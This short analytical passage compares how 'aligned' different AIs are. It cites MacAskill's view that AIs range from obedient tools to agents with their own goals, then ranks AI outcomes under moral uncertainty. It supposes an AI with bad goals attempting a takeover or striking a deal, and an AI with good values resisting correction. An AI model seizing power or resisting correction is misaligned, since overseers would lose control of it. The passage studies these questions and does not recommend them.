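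Obedience also complicates the comparison. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that AIs range, probably along many dimensions, from tools that do whatever their users want to agents with goals of their own. An AI with excellent values might be harder to correct than one with almost no values. An AI with bad goals might still be fairly safe if it preferred a guaranteed share of what it wanted to a gamble on getting everything, because it would have less reason to attempt a takeover and more reason to make a deal. It could be better than an AI whose goals were closer to the right ones but who was more willing to take risks. AIs that follow instructions differ mostly in how reliably they do so, and the value of the future then depends on the people instructing them.

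Even under moral uncertainty, if one AI's future would be at least as good as another's on every theory that someone takes seriously, and better on one of them, it ranks higher however they weigh the theories. An AI that also learned to care about digital minds, but was otherwise identical, might do at least as well on most theories. The cautious AI and the ambitious one can't be ranked this way, because the ambitious one is better on the unbounded theory and worse on the other two, so calling either more aligned depends on how the theories are weighed.
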